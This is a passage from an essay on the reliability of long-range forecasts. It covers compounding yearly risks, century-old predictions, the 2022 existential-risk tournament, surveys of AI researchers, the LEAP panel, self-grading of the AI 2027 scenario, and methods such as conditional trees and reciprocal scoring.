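Researchers can repeat a test of 25-year forecasts with different starting dates, but they have almost no scope to do this for 100-year forecasts. Each of Lunsford and West's series is long enough for only one century-long forecast after the first 48 years of data, and the forecasts for all the countries would cover the same century.

Long-range forecasters also get no feedback. In 1997, Tetlock asked his participants for the probability of nuclear war within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 100-year period ends in 2097, when none of the participants is likely to be working. Weather forecasters improve partly because they learn the next day whether they were right. The essay *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range tournament forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions.

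Small yearly risks also add up over a century in a way that people find hard to judge. If an event has the same chance p every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the yearly risk p is 1%, the chance of the event happening within 100 years is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and using the yearly figure for the whole century would wrongly give 1%. The result is sensitive to p, since a yearly risk of 0.5% gives 39% over a century and a risk of 2% gives 87%. Experience does little to narrow p down, because the chance of going 25 years without the event is 88% if the yearly risk is 0.5% and 78% if it is 1%.

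In the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 5% for the first ten years. Compounded over ten decades, that is 40%, the same as their average for a century. The generalists gave 13% for ten years, which compounds to 75%, but their average for a century was 42%. This doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because if half of them had said 0% and half 26%, correct compounding would have produced an average of 48%.

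Comparing each person's own answers is more reliable. On the questions about weapons and borders, Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave a probability of 10% or more for five years raised it too little for longer periods, and that the proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

A forecast that a singularity will happen "this century" is also a cumulative probability. But the formula assumes a constant yearly chance, which fits this forecast poorly because the chance should rise if progress is accelerating and may fall if growth follows an S-curve.

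### Forecasts made around 1900

Tarsney observed in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate, non-trivial predictions more than a century ahead are very hard to find, while failures are easy to find. The best-known forecasts for 2000 come from *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, which John Elfreth Watkins published in the Ladies' Home Journal in December 1900 after asking experts at scientific institutions for their views. He correctly predicted wireless telephone calls around the world, photographs sent over any distance and ready-cooked meals. He also wrongly predicted that mosquitoes would disappear, that strawberries would grow as large as apples, and that English would drop the letters C, X and Q from everyday use.

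One of his predictions was that "America and its possessions" would have 350 to 500 million people in 2000. The United States had 76 million people in 1900 and had grown by 21% in the previous decade. Extending that rate gives about 510 million for 2000, roughly 80% more than the 281 million counted in that year's census. His range was also too high for the United States alone, but in 1900 the possessions included the Philippines, which became independent in 1946. With the Philippines and Puerto Rico, the total for 2000 is about 360 million, just inside his range. So even the accuracy of a population forecast can depend on which year's borders are used.

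Watkins is famous mainly because some of his predictions came true. In 2012 the BBC published an article about him headlined "Ten 100-year predictions that came true", although his list had more than two dozen. Selection also affects which authors are remembered. Suppose 1,000 writers in 1900 had each made 20 predictions, and each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true. About 11 of the writers would have got six or more right by luck, and later readers would probably quote them and forget the other 989. A fair estimate of accuracy would require collecting forecasts without first looking at the outcomes, including forecasts that no library kept.

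Researchers can use language models to avoid both problems. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) set out to train a model only on text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. This improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

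The levelling-off could mean that events 80 years ahead are no harder to anticipate than events 40 years ahead. But a model trained on text up to 1930 will also assign low probability to words such as "television network", whatever events it predicts, so the levelling-off may only show that the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary has reached its limit. Some later text also leaked into the training data, so the model has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, which makes the first decades after 1930 look easier to predict than they are. If researchers remove the leaked text and ask for probabilities of specific events, such models could make thousands of forecasts over most of a century, without anyone selecting which forecasts are preserved.

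### Whether and when

Some distant outcomes are easier to predict than near ones. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its position is easy to predict a tenth of a second after its release, but hard to predict after a second, when it is swinging chaotically. After an hour it is easy to predict again, because the pendulum hangs straight down. Treisman, a political scientist whom Tetlock and colleagues cite in their reply, says the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over the long run than the short run.

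If this applies to technology, a forecaster could be right that a singularity will happen without knowing when. The table uses the compounding formula to show how that could work for a hypothetical event with a steady 2% chance each year. It gives the chance that the event has happened by a certain time, and the average Brier score of someone who states that chance correctly.

| Years ahead | Chance it has happened | Average Brier score |
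|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 34 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.12 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.02 |

The forecast is hardest at about 34 years, and becomes easy again as the event approaches certainty.

Tetlock's results don't show the improvement at long range, since errors rose with the horizon on both subjects. They don't rule it out either, because only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions had ended in a change after 25 years, and error should still be rising at that stage. On PredictionBook, longer-range questions received slightly better forecasts, but comparing forecasts on the same question reversed the pattern, so the people who wrote the longer-range questions had probably chosen easier ones. Ignoring the dates also raised the success rate in Mullins's collection of old forecasts, as it was bound to do, because without a deadline a late success still counts and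 no prediction can fail.

The argument also depends on having a reason to expect the event eventually. Physicists know that friction will stop the pendulum, but no comparable law determines where technology will settle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the event in the table is impossible, and otherwise it has its 2% chance each year. The probability that it has happened after 200 years is then 49%, and the Brier score is back to 0.25. Extending the forecast horizon further doesn't improve the score, because the remaining doubt is about whether the event can happen at all. For a singularity, that doubt concerns the feedback from better AI to faster research.

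## Using near-term questions to test forecasts of later decades

Nobody can yet score a forecast about whether better AI will keep speeding up research. But people who disagree about that may also disagree about the next few years. Forecasters can therefore attach measurable near-term questions to a distant forecast, score the answers as results arrive, and use the scores to revise the distant forecast. Researchers have tried this with a tournament, repeated surveys and one detailed scenario.

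### How far one answer should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster is weighing two views: that a singularity will happen by 2060 (the early view) and that it won't (the late view). When a near-term question resolves, Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

new odds of early view = old odds × P(result if early) / P(result if late)

She starts by giving the early view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The question is whether an AI system will complete a month-long research project unaided by 2028. The early view gives this a 60% chance and the late view 20%, so a "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A "no" has a 40% chance under the early view and 80% under the late view, so it halves the original odds to 1 to 8, or 11%.

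| Question | Chance if early | Chance if late | Early view after "yes" | Early view after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long research project | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Event that both views expect | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Event that both views doubt | 9% | 1% | 69% | 19% |

The second question is useless for this purpose, however impressive the event may be. A "yes" to the third could change her forecast a lot, but by her own figures the chance of that is only 2.6%, and a "no" would barely change her forecast.

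Three "yes" answers to questions like the first would raise her estimate to 87% if each were independent evidence. If one new AI model caused all three, they would raise it little more than a single "yes" would.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

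Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred. The first three results are scores on standard tests.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
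| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology, so neither group was simply more cautious or better informed. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

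Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not "the trend continues". The baselines did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A person can score well on such questions by expecting little to change, so a good score is weak evidence that they can judge whether a trend will break.

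The organisers had hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserved more trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score enough that it would hide a weak relationship.

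The choice of questions may matter more. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes a finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators. By Bayes' rule, the outcomes of questions on which they agreed could not show which group was right about 2100.

The experts had given each of the four AI results about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of 65 in the experts' favour, but this badly overstates the evidence, because the same few advances in language models lay behind all four results. A factor of two to four is more reasonable. Even that supports only the experts' expectations about AI progress, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting extinction.

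The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1% (last row of the first table), so a "no" would do little to show which group forecast better. According to a breakdown by the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups were furthest apart for 2050, with experts at 46% and superforecasters at 20.5%, although only five domain experts answered. The organisers plan to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would extend Tetlock's 25-year results to a subject that changes much faster.

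### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are a much older source of dates for human-level AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues put the same questions to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put a 50% chance on each.

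| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year. Some of that shift could reflect a change in respondents, because the 2023 survey drew on more conferences.

Wording has a far larger effect. In 2023, asking when machines could do every occupation gave a date 69 years later than asking when they could do every task, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind, so I would put more weight on how answers to a fixed question change than on the date itself.

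Wording also affects estimates of small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey is easier to check if the same people answer every month and some questions resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

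The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's latest dates for AGI, from a survey in April and May. Its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

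Headlines are likely to report 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it never happens this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2058.

The panel's near-term forecasts have already proved too slow in two cases. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% task time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

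Experts also expected AI systems to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. METR's November estimate of about a working week is for the 50% horizon. On METR's logistic curve, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of ten hours if the steepness k is 1, and about five and a half hours if k is 0.7. AI systems are therefore at least close to the experts' 2030 milestone and may already have reached it.

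The other case is whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone and noted that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The prize rules require a two-year wait, which had led some forecasters to give low probabilities. A judge who insisted on an awarded prize would therefore have to leave the question open.

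This is close to an ideal near-term question, because the panel disagreed about it and gave reasons. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance of success by 2030 at 50% or more, at least five times the 10% or less given by the least optimistic quarter. Many of those with low forecasts had argued that current language models could not supply the deep conceptual breakthroughs these problems need. AI's success seriously weakens that argument, but it is much weaker evidence about research where no computer can check the answer.

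LEAP asked its panelists in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above. Both mathematical results came after the spring survey, so these figures don't include any reaction to them.

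LEAP also shows how easily survey answers can be misinterpreted when panelists predict one another's responses. One question asked what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of those scenarios. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for rapid progress while believing its probability was zero. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

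### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, an AI company fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Unlike most such scenarios, it includes dated figures for the period before that.

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, was also the first to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the actual change in each quantity with the change predicted by that date, and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

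| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (72% at the start) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two published curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last row has two grades because the curve on the group's original graph contained an error. Progress was on schedule according to the curve the group meant to publish, but a third too slow according to the one it published.

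The overall figure also depends on how the grader averages. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group didn't want these to dominate the result.

In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had new data, but it had also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The coding test score had risen by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so leaving it out would raise the average even if nothing else had changed. The group also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had shown no progress.

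Outsiders have checked parts of this. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that a prediction about how well AI would operate a computer came true about a month late and three percentage points short. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent website, gives each prediction a status and lists the evidence for and against it, but also uses the group's own grading as a reference point. Self-grading is not always generous. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts, counted 33 (48%) as hits, and found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction.

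The AI Futures Project used its grade to postpone the scenario's later dates. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This arithmetic uses a delay in 2025 to estimate the pace of a process that had not started. The early predictions mostly concern benchmarks, money and chips, while the scenario's later claims depend on AI speeding up AI research enough to produce superintelligence within a year. Someone who expected AI to remain a useful coding tool could have predicted similar revenue, so a correct revenue prediction is little evidence for the later claims.

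METR's November report on Anthropic provided the first substantial evidence on that point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

However, even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A result this surprising is evidence against the model as well as for earlier dates. One of their new methods keeps only the small fraction of simulated futures that were fast enough to match METR's estimate, and gives a median date of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations point mostly to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. The February date relies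 heavily on METR's judgment of evidence the public can't see, but at least two of the simpler methods don't. One extends self-reported productivity gains and gives mid-2028, and the other extends Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated and gives late 2027.

The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August and November updates moved the group's dates earlier again. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't expect the next revision to go in a particular direction, so a run of revisions one way suggests that the earlier ones were too small. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made many of these changes months before. He still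 put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Naam applies his criticism of METR's time horizons to the scenario too, and thinks the scenario is getting further from reality. Both accounts could be right if AI speeds up well-specified research tasks but does poorly at messier work. However, the scenario requires AI to do both kinds of work well.

### Finding better questions

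A question helps only when rival views disagree about it, so researchers have looked for ways to find such questions. One method is a conditional tree, which begins with the distant outcome. Experts name an event that could happen by 2030 and would greatly change their probability of that outcome. They then name an earlier event that would change their probability of the 2030 event, and so on back to the present. At each branch, they state what they would believe if the event happened and if it didn't.

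We can use these answers to rank questions. One simple measure is how far a forecaster expects her forecast to move, on average, once she learns the answer to a question. For the three questions in the first table, the averages are about 13 percentage points, zero and 2.6 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees in 2024 by interviewing 24 experts and superforecasters about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the resulting questions would be about human extinction by 2100. They rated the questions due by 2030 about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites.

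Even a well-chosen question may not settle much. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Their disagreement was mostly about what would happen after 2030.

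The main weakness of conditional trees is that nobody scores the "if" statements. A sceptic may say that an event would double her estimate, then find a reason to dismiss the event when it happens. Writing the statement down beforehand at least lets others see the inconsistency.

AI systems could make such forecasts in large numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The essay also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't reveal causes. This is a serious problem for choosing policies, but it matters less for forecasting a singularity, because an event can be good evidence that one is approaching without helping to cause it.

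### Rewarding agreement between skilled groups

Forecasters also need a reason to think carefully about questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes. Reciprocal scoring gives them one. Two skilled groups answer the same question separately, and each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she can't communicate with the other group and expects its members to reason well, her best strategy is to work out the right answer herself.

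Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in 2021. On questions whose outcomes became known, people rewarded under it were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the real outcome. Two separate teams of superforecasters also gave similar estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their agreement shows that the method gives consistent answers, but doesn't show whether they were right.

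The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is reassuring if skill at predicting other forecasters carries over to predicting the world, but these participants may only have known what a typical forecaster would say.

Reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that both groups share. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately believed 30% would have earned more by answering 2.3%. The outcome revealed that error within three years, but the scoring could reward a shared mistake about a late-century singularity for decades.
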